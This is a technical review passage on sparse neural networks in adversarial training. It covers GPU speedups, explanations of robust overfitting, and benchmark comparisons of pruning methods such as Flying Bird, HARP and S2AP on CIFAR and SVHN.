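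Some recent NVIDIA GPUs can skip zeros when exactly two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. That pattern fixes sparsity at 50%, but ResNet-18 needed about 80% before its robust overfitting clearly shrank.

Badour, van Keulen and Mocanu (2026), in *Beyond Masked Sparsity*, built a layer that never stores the full weight matrix and tested it on an RTX 3070, a consumer GPU. They report that at 90% sparsity, a single layer with 100 million possible connections trains 3.7 times as fast as a dense one. Their detailed results for batches of four examples are less favourable. The sparse layer took 484 microseconds per step, the dense one 497 and the masked one 1,086. The sparse layer was much faster than the dense one only at higher sparsity, taking 64 microseconds at 99%.

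The speed advantage disappeared when they trained a whole network. They used GPT-2, a small language model, and made only its feed-forward layers sparse, so 90% sparsity in those layers removed about 41% of all the weights. Training took 39.9 milliseconds per step for the dense model, 41.7 with a mask and 127.2 with truly sparse layers. Even at 99% sparsity, the sparse version took 70.7 milliseconds. It did use less memory, peaking at 1,498 megabytes at 90% sparsity, compared with 2,032 for the dense model.

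Convolutional networks are probably even harder to speed up with sparsity. Badour and colleagues designed their multiplication routine for very small batches, and on large matrices other sparse routines were already faster at a batch size of four. An early ResNet-18 layer applies each weight at 1,024 positions in each of 128 images, or 131,072 times per pass, and that much reuse favours dense multiplication. Badour and colleagues did train a convolutional network, ResNet-50 on ImageNet, using their layer with RigL, and came within 0.2 points of ordinary RigL's accuracy at 80% to 99% sparsity. That result concerns accuracy, not speed, so it remains unclear how fast a truly sparse ResNet-18 would train.

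### Patterns that do run faster

Sparse networks are easier to speed up when their zeros follow a regular pattern. *Dynamic Sparse Training of Diagonally Sparse Networks* (2025) keeps the active weights along diagonals of each matrix and uses custom GPU routines that exploit this layout. At 90% sparsity, training was up to 1.59 times as fast as with a dense network, and inference was up to 3.1 times as fast. These measured speedups are well below the tenfold gain that having only 10% of the weights active might suggest.

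Another approach removes whole units, which makes the matrices smaller and lets ordinary dense routines run on them directly. *BARTER* (Sui, Mohapatra and colleagues, 2026) does this for transformers that classify images. It starts with a small network and moves attention heads and feed-forward channels between layers during training. To do so, it removes the least useful unit from one layer, duplicates a useful one in another, and resizes the matrices. RigL's method of growing connections would not work here because it needs gradients for connections that no longer exist.

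At 90% sparsity on an NVIDIA L40, a data centre GPU, their method trained one transformer 5.8 times as fast as masked RigL, with accuracy 0.88 points lower, and a second one 1.73 times as fast, with accuracy 1.57 points lower. On an iPhone 13 Pro Max, one training epoch took 1,727 seconds for the dense network, 1,699 for masked RigL at 70% sparsity, and 610 for the compact network.

| Method | Zeros | Sparsity | Hardware | Training speed against dense |
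|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask (Badour and colleagues) | Scattered | 90% in feed-forward layers | RTX 3070 | 4% slower |
| Truly sparse layers (Badour and colleagues) | Scattered | 90% in feed-forward layers | RTX 3070 | 3.2 times slower |
| Custom routines (*Dynamic Sparse Training of Diagonally Sparse Networks*) | Diagonal | 90% | GPU | Up to 1.59 times faster |
| Masked RigL (Sui and colleagues) | Scattered | 70% | iPhone 13 Pro Max | 2% faster |
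| Compact matrices (Sui and colleagues) | Whole units removed | 70% | iPhone 13 Pro Max | 2.8 times faster |

All of these measurements come from ordinary training. Adversarial training repeats the same forward and backward passes for each attack step, so a network that runs faster in ordinary training should also run faster in adversarial training. It is less certain that the network would stay robust, because removing whole channels produces something close to a narrow dense network, and the narrow dense networks in the 2022 experiments were less robust than Flying Bird+ networks with scattered zeros. Chen and colleagues left channel- and block-wise sparsity to future work.

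## Why sparsity might reduce robust overfitting

A sufficiently sparse ResNet-18 loses less robust accuracy late in training than a dense one. There are three plausible explanations, and more than one may be right. The sparse network may have too few weights to memorize the attacked training images. It may settle in a flatter part of the loss surface, where small changes to the weights barely change the loss. Or it may be worse at learning labels that the attack has made partly wrong. Published experiments give the most support to the first explanation, but it accounts only for how far robust accuracy falls from its peak. The height of the peak depends more on where in the network the remaining weights are.

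### A small dense network as a control

If sparsity helps only by reducing the number of weights, a dense network with equally few weights should overfit as little as a sparse one. Chen and colleagues tested this by training such dense networks. They did not explain how they built them, but their operation counts imply that they narrowed every layer by the same factor. A layer's weights are proportional to its input channels times its output channels, so keeping a share c of the channels leaves about c² of the weights. Chen and colleagues' operation count includes the output channels a second time, so it shrinks to c³. A network with 10% of the weights has c = 0.316 and c³ = 3.2%, and the count they list for it is 3.1% of the full-width network's. For the control matching 80% sparsity, the expected share is 8.9% and the listed share is 9.0%.

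The control for 90% sparsity is a dense network with about 20 channels where ResNet-18 has 64. On CIFAR-10, its robust accuracy fell 1.33 points after its peak, compared with 7.49 for the full network, but its peak was 4.29 points lower than the full network's. Making the network smaller removed most of the robust overfitting without any sparsity.

The next table extends the comparison to ten ResNet-18 networks at each size, the narrow dense one and the nine sparse ones. Each cell gives the lowest and highest of the ten values.

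| Sparsity | Weights (millions) | CIFAR-10 peak | CIFAR-10 decline | CIFAR-100 peak | CIFAR-100 decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2 | 51.10 | 7.49 | 26.93 | 7.31 |
| 80% | 2.2 | 49.04–51.70 | 4.02–5.35 | 24.40–26.87 | 2.57–5.09 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 46.81–50.97 | 1.33–3.20 | 23.61–26.26 | 0.80–3.07 |
| 95% | 0.6 | 45.64–49.62 | 0.53–1.46 | – | – |

On CIFAR-10, the decline depends largely on the number of weights, regardless of how they were chosen. The peak varies more with the method, by about four points at 90% sparsity. Chen and colleagues pointed out that the small dense networks and the randomly pruned ones did worst, and concluded that the pattern of connections matters as well as capacity. This is true of robust accuracy, but at 90% sparsity the small dense network had a smaller decline than all nine sparse networks on both data sets.

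At the final checkpoint on CIFAR-10, Flying Bird+ at 90% sparsity was 5.66 points above the full dense network. The small dense control was 1.87 points above it, so about a third of the gain came from having fewer weights and the rest from using them better. On CIFAR-100, the small network accounted for 3.19 of the 4.54 points gained.

Using the weights better mostly means pruning the early layers less, since they have few weights. The narrow network keeps about 10% of the weights in each layer. Under the layer quotas that Flying Bird uses, a 64-channel layer keeps roughly 70% of its weights at 90% sparsity, while a 512-channel layer keeps about 4%. Spreading the weights thinly over full-width layers is not enough by itself, because random masks with the same sparsity in every layer peaked within 0.35 points of the narrow dense networks at all three sparsities.

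The control doesn't show that a smaller decline always comes from memorizing less. Judging by its gap and final test accuracy, the small dense network for 80% sparsity had 65.9% robust accuracy on its training images, and it declined by 4.86 points. Flying Bird+ at 90% sparsity had a similar 64.4% but declined by only 1.61 points. Dense networks with similar robust accuracy on their training images can differ as much. The ReLU ResNet-18 of Singla and colleagues overfitted far less than that of Chen and colleagues, although both ended with about 82%.

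### A threshold in the number of weights

Sparsity may have failed to help the much larger WRN-34-10 because overfitting shrinks only when the absolute number of remaining weights falls below some threshold, and that network still exceeds the threshold at 90% sparsity.

The weight counts fit this idea. A 3×3 convolutional layer has nine weights for each pair of input and output channels, and adding up the layers gives 46.1 million weights for WRN-34-10 and 11.2 million for ResNet-18. WRN-34-10 keeps 4.6 million at 90% sparsity, and ResNet-18 keeps 4.5 million at 60%. With Flying Bird, each lost about eight points after its peak, and with Flying Bird+ they lost 7.33 and 6.28 points respectively. The declines were similar at about the same number of weights despite very different sparsity levels, which suggests that the percentage removed is not what matters.

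Dong and colleagues found something similar in dense networks. In their very long training runs, robust test error fell throughout training in a small Wide ResNet, with no robust overfitting. In a medium-sized one it rose and stayed up, and in a relatively large one it rose and then fell again. Above the threshold, extra weights may stop making robust overfitting worse, since Rice and colleagues found a slightly smaller decline in robust performance when they doubled the width of an already wide network.

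If there is a threshold number of weights, it depends on the architecture, and probably on the data set too. VGG-16 at 90% sparsity keeps about 1.5 million weights, fewer than ResNet-18 at 80%. All nine sparse ResNet-18s at 80% lost less robust accuracy than their dense original on CIFAR-100, but three of the nine sparse VGG-16s at 90% lost slightly more than theirs.

One could test the threshold idea directly by training WRN-34-10 at 95% and 97.5% sparsity, which leaves 2.3 and 1.15 million weights, about as many as ResNet-18 has at 80% and 90%. If the idea is right, the decline should drop from about eight points to four or five at 95% sparsity, and to between one and three at 97.5%. The test should hold sparsity constant throughout training, use several random seeds and include narrow dense Wide ResNets as controls, such as WRN-34-2, which has about 1.9 million weights. If the sparse networks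 still lost eight points, the similar declines at 4.5 million weights would probably be a coincidence.

### Flatter loss surfaces

The argument for flatness is that the loss on test images differs slightly from the loss on training images, and this difference raises the loss less in a flat valley than in a steep one. Suppose the training loss along one weight w is a(w − 1)², and the test loss is the same curve shifted by 0.1 along w. Training settles at w = 1, where the test loss is 0.01a. This is 1.0 in a steep valley with a = 100, but only 0.01 in a flat one with a = 1.

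Chen and colleagues used this argument for both their static and their dynamic method. They plotted the loss around the finished networks at 90% sparsity and observed that it was much flatter for Flying Bird and Flying Bird+ than for the dense network. They also plotted the loss around networks at 30% sparsity and described the one with the Robust Bird mask as a flatter starting point for adversarial training.

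The Robust Bird plots are weak evidence because they show 30% sparsity, far below the level at which robust overfitting shrank. Robust Bird also resets its weights before adversarial training, so only flatness that comes from the mask could carry over to that training.

A surface plot shows only two directions at a time, while ResNet-18 has 11 million. How steep the surface looks also depends on the scale of the weights. In a ReLU network, multiplying the weights into a unit by ten and dividing the weights out of it by ten leaves every output unchanged. But a change of 0.01 in an outgoing weight then has ten times the effect, so the surface looks steeper in that direction. Chen and colleagues gave no numerical measure of flatness that could correct for this.

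*Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) measured flatness, which it said earlier work had assessed only by eye. Across the study's models, those whose robust loss was flatter around the trained weights also generalized better. This makes the flatness explanation more plausible, but the correlation does not establish that flatness improves generalization. A network may instead have a flatter loss because it memorized fewer attacked images.

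Flatness can also mean that the loss changes smoothly as the image changes. Singla and colleagues studied this using activation functions with different curvature, meaning how sharply the function bends. For a two-layer network with first-layer weights W₁, output weights w₂ and activation σ, the curvature of the output with respect to the image x is

$$\nabla_x^2 f(x) = W_1^{\top}\,\mathrm{diag}\big(\sigma''(W_1x)\odot w_2\big)\,W_1$$

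If the second derivative σ'' is small, so is this matrix, and under their assumptions the attacker then needs a larger perturbation to change the label. Sparsity could help too, since a zero in w₂ removes a term from the formula. But the formula doesn't apply directly to ReLU, the usual activation in ResNet-18, because ReLU's second derivative is zero everywhere except at its kink.

In their experiments, the robust generalization gap on CIFAR-10 narrowed steadily as curvature fell, from 45.06 points for the most curved activation to 7.24 for SiLU, the least curved. Even with every weight in use, SiLU reached only 56.15% robust accuracy on the training images, compared with 82.46% for ReLU. Much like removing weights, changing the activation reduced overfitting but also lowered the network's peak robustness. Having few weights is only one of many reasons a network may fit the training data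 less closely.

### Minimizing sharpness when choosing the mask

Piras, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *S2AP*, made flatness part of the pruning objective. Their method adds to pruning methods that rank weights by trained scores, such as HYDRA and HARP, which also learns how sparse each layer should be. Small changes in the scores can change the mask. If four weights have scores of 0.50, 0.31, 0.30 and 0.10 and the method keeps two, lowering the second score by 0.02 replaces the second weight with the third. S2AP looks for scores at which such changes do little harm:

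$$\min_{s}\;\max_{z}\;\hat{L}\big(w\odot M(s+z,\,k)\big)\quad\text{with}\quad \|z_l\|\le\gamma\,\|s_l\|$$

Here w stands for the frozen weights, s for the scores, and M for the mask that keeps the k highest scores. L̂ is the loss on attacked images, and z is a change to the scores. The limit γ applies in each layer l separately. Each training step has three parts:

1. Attack the images with PGD, using the current pruned network.
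2. Shift the scores one step in the direction that raises the loss, within the limit.
3. Compute the gradient at the shifted scores and use it to update the original ones.

Piras and colleagues trained a dense network for 100 epochs, searched for a pruning mask for 20, and fine-tuned the pruned network for another 100. During fine-tuning, they also perturbed the remaining weights, as in adversarial weight perturbation. The next table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The dense network scored 49.36% before pruning.

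| Sparsity | HARP | HARP with S2AP | HYDRA | HYDRA with S2AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 48.86 | 50.10 | 47.55 | 48.30 |
| 90% | 49.47 | 50.34 | 46.76 | 47.27 |
| 95% | 48.29 | 49.50 | 42.95 | 44.21 |
| 99% | 42.24 | 42.98 | 36.10 | 37.24 |

Across three architectures on CIFAR-10, S2AP helped in 23 of 24 comparisons, by 0.7 points on average. Some gains were small compared with the spread between runs. For example, the gain for HYDRA at 90% sparsity was 0.51 points, with standard deviations above one. Results on SVHN varied much more. With HYDRA on WRN-28-4, S2AP reduced the score by 5.1 points at 95% sparsity and raised it by 11.2 at 99%.

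The gains in the table reflect both a flatter mask search and a different fine-tuning method. Piras and colleagues also measured the ResNet-18 networks before fine-tuning, which shows the effect of the mask search alone. For HARP, S2AP changed robust accuracy by +0.67, +0.18, −0.61 and +0.87 points at the four sparsities, an average of about 0.3. After fine-tuning, the average gain was 1.0. Most of HARP's gain on this network therefore appeared during fine-tuning, and it may come from weight perturbation, which also helps dense networks. With HYDRA, more of the gain came from the mask.

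In their measurements, flatter networks were not always more robust. In all eight comparisons on ResNet-18, perturbing the weights instead of the scores during the mask search gave lower robust accuracy before fine-tuning than no perturbation. They measured sharpness as the largest rise in loss from a small change in the scores. With the largest change they allowed, the rise for HARP without S2AP was 0.221 at 80% sparsity and 0.109 at 99%. The sparsest network was the flattest by this measure but the least robust.

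S2AP measures accuracy after pruning but provides very little evidence about robust overfitting, because Piras and colleagues report one robust accuracy per network and don't compare the best and final checkpoints. Their "robust generalization gap" is clean accuracy minus robust accuracy, so it does not measure how much a network has memorized. To test the flatness explanation, they would need to compare the decline in robust accuracy during fine-tuning with and without sharpness minimization, at the same sparsity and training accuracy.

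One of their side experiments, relevant to the small dense control, used HARP without S2AP to remove whole channels, which leaves a narrower dense network with a different width in each layer. A ResNet-18 pruned this way to a fifteenth of its operations kept 48.28% robust accuracy, about a point below its dense parent. It started from the parent's trained weights, so it isn't directly comparable to a network trained from scratch, but it suggests that a small dense network does worse than it could when every layer is narrowed equally. VGG-16 kept only 37.38% at the same reduction, so the result doesn't hold for every architecture.

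### Noisy labels

Dong and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to label noise, meaning that the network memorizes labels that no longer quite match the attacked images. They proved a lower limit on the share of wrong labels, p, for an attack on an ideal classifier that knows the true label probabilities:

$$p \;\ge\; \frac{\epsilon}{2}\,(1-q)\,\frac{\sigma_m}{L} \;-\; \frac{\epsilon^2}{4}\,\sigma_M \;-\; r_N$$

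Here ε is the size of the perturbation and q is the quality of the data, the average probability that a clean image belongs to its labelled class. L limits how fast the classifier's probabilities change with the image, and σ_m and σ_M limit their curvature. The last term, r_N, is a sampling error that shrinks as the number of images grows. For small ε, the limit rises with the size of the perturbation and falls as the images become less ambiguous.

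Dong and colleagues tested both predictions on CIFAR-10. They varied the size of the perturbation and, in a separate experiment, selected the training images that an ensemble of networks classified most confidently. Robust overfitting decreased with smaller perturbations and with clearer images, as the theory predicts.

The theory has consequences for sparse networks, although the main experiments didn't include them. A sparse network with too few weights to learn the mismatched labels should overfit less. A moderately sparse one may do worse than a dense one, because it can still learn those labels but has less capacity left to limit the damage. *Sparse Double Descent* (2022) found that moderately sparse networks sometimes did worse than dense ones when wrong labels were added to the training data. In one experiment, with 40% of the CIFAR-100 labels wrong, test accuracy first fell and then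 recovered as pruning increased.

Chen and colleagues' VGG-16 results on CIFAR-100 follow the same pattern. At 80% sparsity, all seven networks with fixed masks finished below the dense one. All seven did better at 90%, and four beat the dense network. This is suggestive, but it comes from single runs at two levels of sparsity, and ResNet-18 on the same data set has no such dip at 80%. The pattern may also be unrelated to labels, since there are other reasons networks can get worse and then better as their capacity changes.

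Dong and colleagues corrected the labels with tuned self-distillation, which almost eliminated the decline on CIFAR-10 and raised the peak without removing any weights. Sparse networks also declined less, but their peaks were no higher on average. Sparsity may therefore work differently from label correction, or it may work in the same way and lose the gain at the peak because the network has less capacity.

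The main experiments can't separate the capacity explanation from the label noise explanation, because both predict that a sparse network will learn fewer of its training images. The two explanations differ in which images they predict it will fail to learn. Researchers could test this by giving a random 10% of the training images wrong labels, then training a sparse network and a narrow dense one to the same robust accuracy on the correctly labelled images. If the sparse network learned fewer of the wrong labels, its pattern of connections would be filtering out noise. If both learned the same number, the number of weights would be enough to explain the result.

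## Later tests of sparse robust networks, 2023 to 2026

Other researchers have since rerun Robust Bird and Flying Bird under AutoAttack, tried further sparse methods in adversarial training, and tested sparse networks on images damaged by noise and blur. In these tests, Flying Bird was one of the best methods for producing a small robust network. The later studies provide much less evidence on robust overfitting, because none of them reports each network's accuracy at both its best and its final checkpoint.

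### Robust Bird and Flying Bird in a common benchmark

*Adversarial Pruning* (Piras, Pintor and colleagues, 2024) surveyed more than 50 papers and found 26 methods for making a robust network sparse. The papers used different networks, sparsities and attacks, so their results were hard to compare. Only nine of the 26 methods had been tested with AutoAttack according to the survey's text, or ten according to its table.

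Piras and colleagues found usable code for 11 pruning methods and ran it with ResNet-18 and VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They ran methods that remove single weights at 90%, 95% and 99% sparsity, and methods that remove whole filters at 50%, 75% and 90%. This gave 168 combinations, although some SVHN runs failed. They tested the networks with AutoAttack at ε = 8/255 on the whole test set. To keep the comparison fair, they trained HYDRA without its usual extra images, and they left out BSR-Net because they could not get its code to work on these networks.

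The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for seven of the ten methods that remove individual weights. TwinRep, from Li and colleagues, represents each weight as a product of two trainable numbers. PwoA prunes a robust network and then trains it to imitate the original dense network, without new adversarial examples. RADMM uses a constrained optimization method to push a robust network towards sparsity before pruning it.

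| Method | When it prunes | ResNet-18, 90% | 95% | 99% | VGG-16, 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying Bird | During training | 46.49 | 46.10 | 42.02 | 43.95 | 44.47 | 40.49 |
| HARP | After training | 45.40 | 45.69 | 45.50 | 42.83 | 41.21 | 42.02 |
| Robust Bird | Before training | 43.35 | 44.60 | 37.08 | 41.62 | 41.80 | 37.46 |
| HYDRA | After training | 43.34 | 42.45 | 38.80 | 43.81 | 42.61 | 35.56 |
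| TwinRep | During training | 42.93 | 41.47 | 36.10 | 41.84 | 40.81 | 38.49 |
| PwoA | After training | 45.35 | 41.25 | 28.95 | 30.49 | 26.39 | 15.43 |
| RADMM | After training | 43.68 | 42.56 | 37.21 | 39.92 | 38.44 | 31.30 |

The other three methods scored below RADMM in every column, though Piras and colleagues could not reproduce the published results for two of them.

Flying Bird ranked first in four of the six columns and second to HARP in the other two, both at 99% sparsity. Robust Bird ranked between third and fifth out of ten. Its score on ResNet-18 rose from 43.35% to 44.60% when sparsity increased from 90% to 95%. Weaker overfitting could explain the rise, but so could chance, since the figures are given without spreads. According to the survey, Robust Bird searches for its mask with adversarial training, whereas Chen and colleagues used ordinary training by default. If the benchmark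 did use adversarial training for the search, the difference should be small, because masks from the two kinds of training performed within half a point of each other at 90% and 95% sparsity in the 2022 experiments.

The results on SVHN are more erratic. On VGG-16, Flying Bird was the most robust method at all three sparsities, with 49.04%, 49.94% and 48.80%, and no other method passed 46%. On ResNet-18, it scored only 39.81% at 90% sparsity, about seven points behind TwinRep, but ranked first at 95% with 47.43%. Piras and colleagues had to adapt the Flying Bird and Robust Bird code to SVHN, and they based their conclusions mainly on CIFAR-10.

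### How far the scores fell

Piras and colleagues also compared their AutoAttack results with the PGD figures in the original papers. They call the difference an overestimate of robustness.

| Network | Sparsity | PGD, 2022 paper | AutoAttack, benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Bird, ResNet-18 | 90% | 49.09 | 43.35 | 5.74 |
| Robust Bird, ResNet-18 | 95% | 47.53 | 44.60 | 2.93 |
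| Flying Bird, ResNet-18 | 90% | 50.97 | 46.49 | 4.48 |
| Flying Bird, ResNet-18 | 95% | 49.62 | 46.10 | 3.52 |
| Robust Bird, VGG-16 | 90% | 47.09 | 41.62 | 5.47 |
| Flying Bird, VGG-16 | 90% | 48.45 | 43.95 | 4.50 |

Two of these differences (3.52 and 5.47) correct subtraction errors in the published table.

Most of the drop comes from the change of attack. Chen and colleagues' dense ResNet-18 lost 3.69 points when they switched from PGD to AutoAttack, so a drop of 3.5 to 4.5 points for Flying Bird is about what to expect from any adversarially trained network of this kind. Robust Bird lost about two points more than that at 90% sparsity, which may reflect a weaker rerun, a less reliable original figure, or both.

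The benchmark also adds AutoAttack figures at 90% sparsity, which the 2022 results lacked. Flying Bird's 46.49% is 0.92 points below the best checkpoint of Chen and colleagues' dense ResNet-18 and 4.90 points above its final one. This score probably comes from Flying Bird's best checkpoint. In the 2022 experiments at 80% sparsity, Flying Bird's accuracy was 4.07 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD at its best checkpoint and 2.80 points lower at its final one. At 90%, the benchmark score is 4.48 points below the best checkpoint's 2022 PGD accuracy and 1.61 points below the final one's, so the best checkpoint fits better. If so, Flying Bird again comes close to an early-stopped dense network without passing it.

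### Which dense network to compare with

The benchmark includes dense networks only for the methods that start from one. The four dense ResNet-18s were trained on the same CIFAR-10 images, but their accuracy under AutoAttack ranges from 43.50% to 49.48%.

| Dense parent of | ResNet-18, dense | ResNet-18, pruned to 90% | VGG-16, dense | VGG-16, pruned to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAD | 43.50 | 41.10 | 40.30 | 39.80 |
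| RADMM | 44.42 | 43.68 | 41.59 | 39.92 |
| HYDRA | 46.92 | 43.34 | 42.78 | 43.81 |
| HARP | 49.48 | 45.40 | 45.09 | 42.83 |

The MAD method estimates how much each weight matters to the network's behaviour under attack. Flying Bird at 90% sparsity beats two of the four dense ResNet-18s and three of the four dense VGG-16s, but it is 2.99 points behind the best dense ResNet-18 and 1.14 points behind the best dense VGG-16. Whether sparsity looks better or worse than density therefore depends on which dense network is used for comparison. HARP's is the fairest of the four because it is the best trained, and nothing in the table suggests that it used resources unavailable to the others.

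The training recipe matters just as much for the sparse networks. In the S2AP experiments, HARP without S2AP reached 49.47% on ResNet-18 at 90% sparsity and 48.29% at 95%, from a dense network with 49.36%. In the benchmark it reached 45.40% and 45.69%, from a dense network with nearly the same score. The gap between the two HARP results at 90% sparsity is 4.07 points, much larger than Flying Bird's 1.09-point lead over HARP in the benchmark. At 99% sparsity, HARP did better in the benchmark, with 45.50% against 42.24% in the S2AP experiments. Flying Bird's first place therefore applies to one set of training runs, and a better-tuned HARP would probably have taken it.

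The benchmark does well on two items in the checklist for a fair test, architecture and attack strength. However, it gives one score per network instead of one per checkpoint, keeps each method's own training recipe, does not report variation across random seeds and does not equalize weight averaging. Its dense networks are starting points for pruning, and none is a counterpart to Flying Bird trained with the same settings.

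### Robustness at other perturbation sizes

A score at 8/255 measures robustness at one perturbation size. Piras and colleagues also drew robustness curves, which plot accuracy against perturbation size. They used an attack that searches for the smallest perturbation that fools the network on each image, so a single run gives the whole curve. If the smallest successful perturbations for four images are 2/255, 5/255, 9/255 and 12/255, robust accuracy is 75% at 4/255 and 50% at 8/255.

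In a comparison of HYDRA, HARP and Flying Bird on CIFAR-10, HARP was the most robust against small perturbations and HYDRA against large ones. Flying Bird usually led only in a narrow range around ε = 8/255, the perturbation size that papers conventionally report. Its rank therefore depends partly on the choice of ε, and a user who expects weaker or stronger attacks might do better with another method.

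### Uneven layers and whole filters

Piras and colleagues ran an experiment that may help explain why some sparse networks do better. They removed the smallest weights from a robust network, first with the same sparsity in every layer and then with LAMP, a formula that sets a different sparsity for each layer without extra training.

| Network and sparsity | Equal layers | LAMP | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
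| ResNet-18, 90% | 39.69 | 42.19 | 2.50 |
| ResNet-18, 95% | 37.57 | 39.94 | 2.37 |
| ResNet-18, 99% | 30.04 | 36.98 | 6.94 |
| VGG-16, 90% | 35.54 | 40.12 | 4.58 |
| VGG-16, 95% | 32.47 | 37.81 | 5.34 |
| VGG-16, 99% | 27.52 | 33.07 | 5.55 |

The uneven distribution added between 2.4 and 6.9 points, enough for this simple method to outperform some of the elaborate ones. This agrees with the 2022 comparison of random masks, where layer quotas also accounted for most of the gain.

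The researchers suggest that Flying Bird and HARP perform best because they find the best sparsity for each layer. That is true of HARP, which learns the layer sparsities. Flying Bird sets them with a formula before training and appears to keep them fixed, so its success is better evidence for varying sparsity across layers than for optimizing it.

Removing whole filters usually reduced robustness more than removing single weights. At 90% sparsity on ResNet-18, HARP scored 41.59% with filters removed and 45.40% with single weights removed, while PwoA scored 28.56% and 45.35%. TwinRep was the exception, with 44.30% for filters and 42.93% for weights, and it was also slightly better with filters on VGG-16. Its ResNet-18 with filters removed scored about two points lower than Flying Bird's at the same sparsity, but would need no special routines to benefit from its smaller size. TwinRep saves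 nothing during training, though, because it trains two numbers for every weight of the dense network.

### Correcting noisy gradients

AGENT, the method in *Balance is Essence* that offsets the noisier gradients of sparse networks, replaces the usual batch gradient with

$$\hat g = g_{\mathrm{new}} - c\,\big(g_{\mathrm{old}} - \tilde g\big)$$

Here g_new is the batch's gradient at the current weights, g_old is the same batch's gradient at the weights saved at the start of the epoch, and g̃ is the gradient over the whole training set at those saved weights. The difference g_old − g̃ measures how unrepresentative the batch was at the saved weights. If the batch is still unrepresentative in the same way, subtracting the difference removes some of the noise.

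For example, suppose that for one weight the three gradients are 0.30, 0.25 and 0.10. At the old copy, the batch overstated the gradient by 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15. The corrected gradient is 0.15 with c = 1 and 0.285 with c = 0.1.

Earlier methods for dense networks set c to 1, which works only if old gradients correlate strongly with new ones. In trained ResNet-50s, the correlation between gradients before and after adding a little noise to the weights was 0.60 for the dense network, 0.46 at 50% sparsity and 0.32 at 80%. AGENT therefore re-estimates c before each epoch, from how the losses at the old and new weights vary together, and multiplies the estimate by 0.1.

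A second reason for the small multiplier is that, in adversarial training, the method computes g_old on attacked images and g̃ on clean ones, so their difference includes the effect of the attack as well as batch noise. Without the multiplier, a VGG-16 at 90% sparsity finished adversarial training with 9.5% robust accuracy, and one at 99% never rose above the 10% expected from guessing.

The next table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for VGG-16 under plain adversarial training, with and without the correction. Both cases use BSR-Net's sparse training method.

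| Epoch | BSR-Net, 90% | With correction, 90% | BSR-Net, 99% | With correction, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 37.8 | 45.2 | 34.9 | 39.4 |
| 90 | 33.6 | 44.8 | 35.8 | 39.8 |
| 140 | 46.5 | 43.8 | 40.8 | 41.2 |
| 200 | 43.3 | 44.6 | 42.2 | 42.0 |

The correction helps early on, by 11 points at epoch 90 and 90% sparsity, but hardly at all by the end of training. It would be useful to someone who can train for only 70 epochs. The early lead may be inflated, because both versions used a learning rate schedule with drops at epochs 50 and 100, which the researchers chose because their method learns quickly.

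Of the later results, these come closest to showing how a sparse network's robust accuracy changes during training. At 90% sparsity, BSR-Net lost 3.2 points between epochs 140 and 200, while the corrected version stayed within a range of 1.4 points throughout. But BSR-Net's 46.5% at epoch 140 was higher than any of the corrected version's values, so stopping there would have favoured plain BSR-Net. With the TRADES loss, plain BSR-Net improved from 45.1% at epoch 140 to 47.2% at epoch 200 and finished a point ahead of the corrected version. The results cover only four epochs, and accuracy changes by as much as 13 points between two of them, so they are too few to establish whether the correction reduces robust overfitting.

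On SVHN with the TRADES loss, the corrected networks had higher clean accuracy and lower robust accuracy than BSR-Net in all four comparisons. The paper lists a "small decrease" in robust accuracy among its limitations, which fits three of the comparisons, where the decrease was 0.8 to 1.8 points. In the fourth, WRN-28-4 at 90% sparsity, robust accuracy was 46.2%, compared with 55.6% for BSR-Net, and clean accuracy was 95.5%, compared with 92.8%.

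Measured running time per epoch was 25% longer than BSR-Net's, compared with the 18% estimated by counting passes. If the method needs 52.1% fewer epochs, as in its best reported case, it would save about 40% of the total time. The study does not meet the checklist because its main comparisons are between sparse networks, its only adversarially trained dense network appears just in a learning-speed curve, and it tests robustness with PGD but not AutoAttack.

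### Sparse training with less data

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2024) asked in *Are Sparse Neural Networks Better Hard Sample Learners?* whether sparse networks handle difficult training images better. They counted adversarial examples as difficult, along with damaged images and images that are hard for a network to classify.

For the adversarial part, they trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, using the same learning rate drops and weight decay as Chen and colleagues. They compared a dense network with five sparse ones at 80% and 90% sparsity:

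- SET, the dynamic method of Mocanu and colleagues, which adds connections at random.
- SNIP, which chooses a fixed mask before training.
- Gradual pruning, which removes weights in steps as training goes on.
- One-shot pruning of a fully trained network, followed by retraining from its trained weights.
- A lottery ticket version of the same, which resets the weights to their original random values before retraining.

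At 90% sparsity, most of the sparse networks kept about the same clean accuracy as the dense one and had higher accuracy under 20-step PGD. SET, which regrows connections at random, did slightly better than the others on both data sets, even SNIP, which uses gradients to choose its mask. The study did not test any method that uses gradients to add connections during training, as Flying Bird does, so it cannot show whether random or gradient-based regrowth works better.

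Xiao and colleagues trained the dense network for its full schedule and evaluated only the final checkpoint. With nearly the same settings, the robust accuracy of Chen and colleagues' dense ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 had fallen from 26.93% to 19.62% by the end of training. A sparse network could beat that final score by several points and still trail an early-stopped dense network. The study thus agrees with the 2022 result that sparsity limits the damage from training too long, but it adds no evidence on how sparsity compares with early stopping. It also did not use AutoAttack or weight averaging, and it presents its adversarial results only as charts.

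Xiao and colleagues also repeated the experiment with a random half of the training images, and the sparse networks still did better under attack than dense ones in most cases. With fewer images, a dense network can memorize each one more easily, so a remedy for memorization should remain useful. The strongest dense networks instead train on millions of generated images, which leaves little robust overfitting to remove.

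Their experiments on hard images in ordinary training also support uneven layers. To find the hard images, they trained a network and measured the distance between its predicted probabilities and the correct answer. If a network gives a photograph of a cat 60% for cat, 30% for dog and 10% for truck, the distance is 0.51. If it gives 98%, 1% and 1%, the distance is 0.02. They then trained new networks only on the images with the largest distances. With 30% of the data, SET and SNIP clearly beat the dense network, especially at high sparsity.

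Both methods keep more of the weights in the early layers. Xiao and colleagues tested the effect of this with random masks that never change. Masks that used the ERK rule to give the early layers more connections did about as well as the dense network or better, while masks with the same sparsity in every layer did worse. The distribution of connections across layers was not the only factor, because one-shot pruning did well with relatively sparse early layers. But one-shot pruning kept weights from the trained dense network, and the lottery ticket version, which had a similar distribution but reset the weights, did worse.

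### Language models

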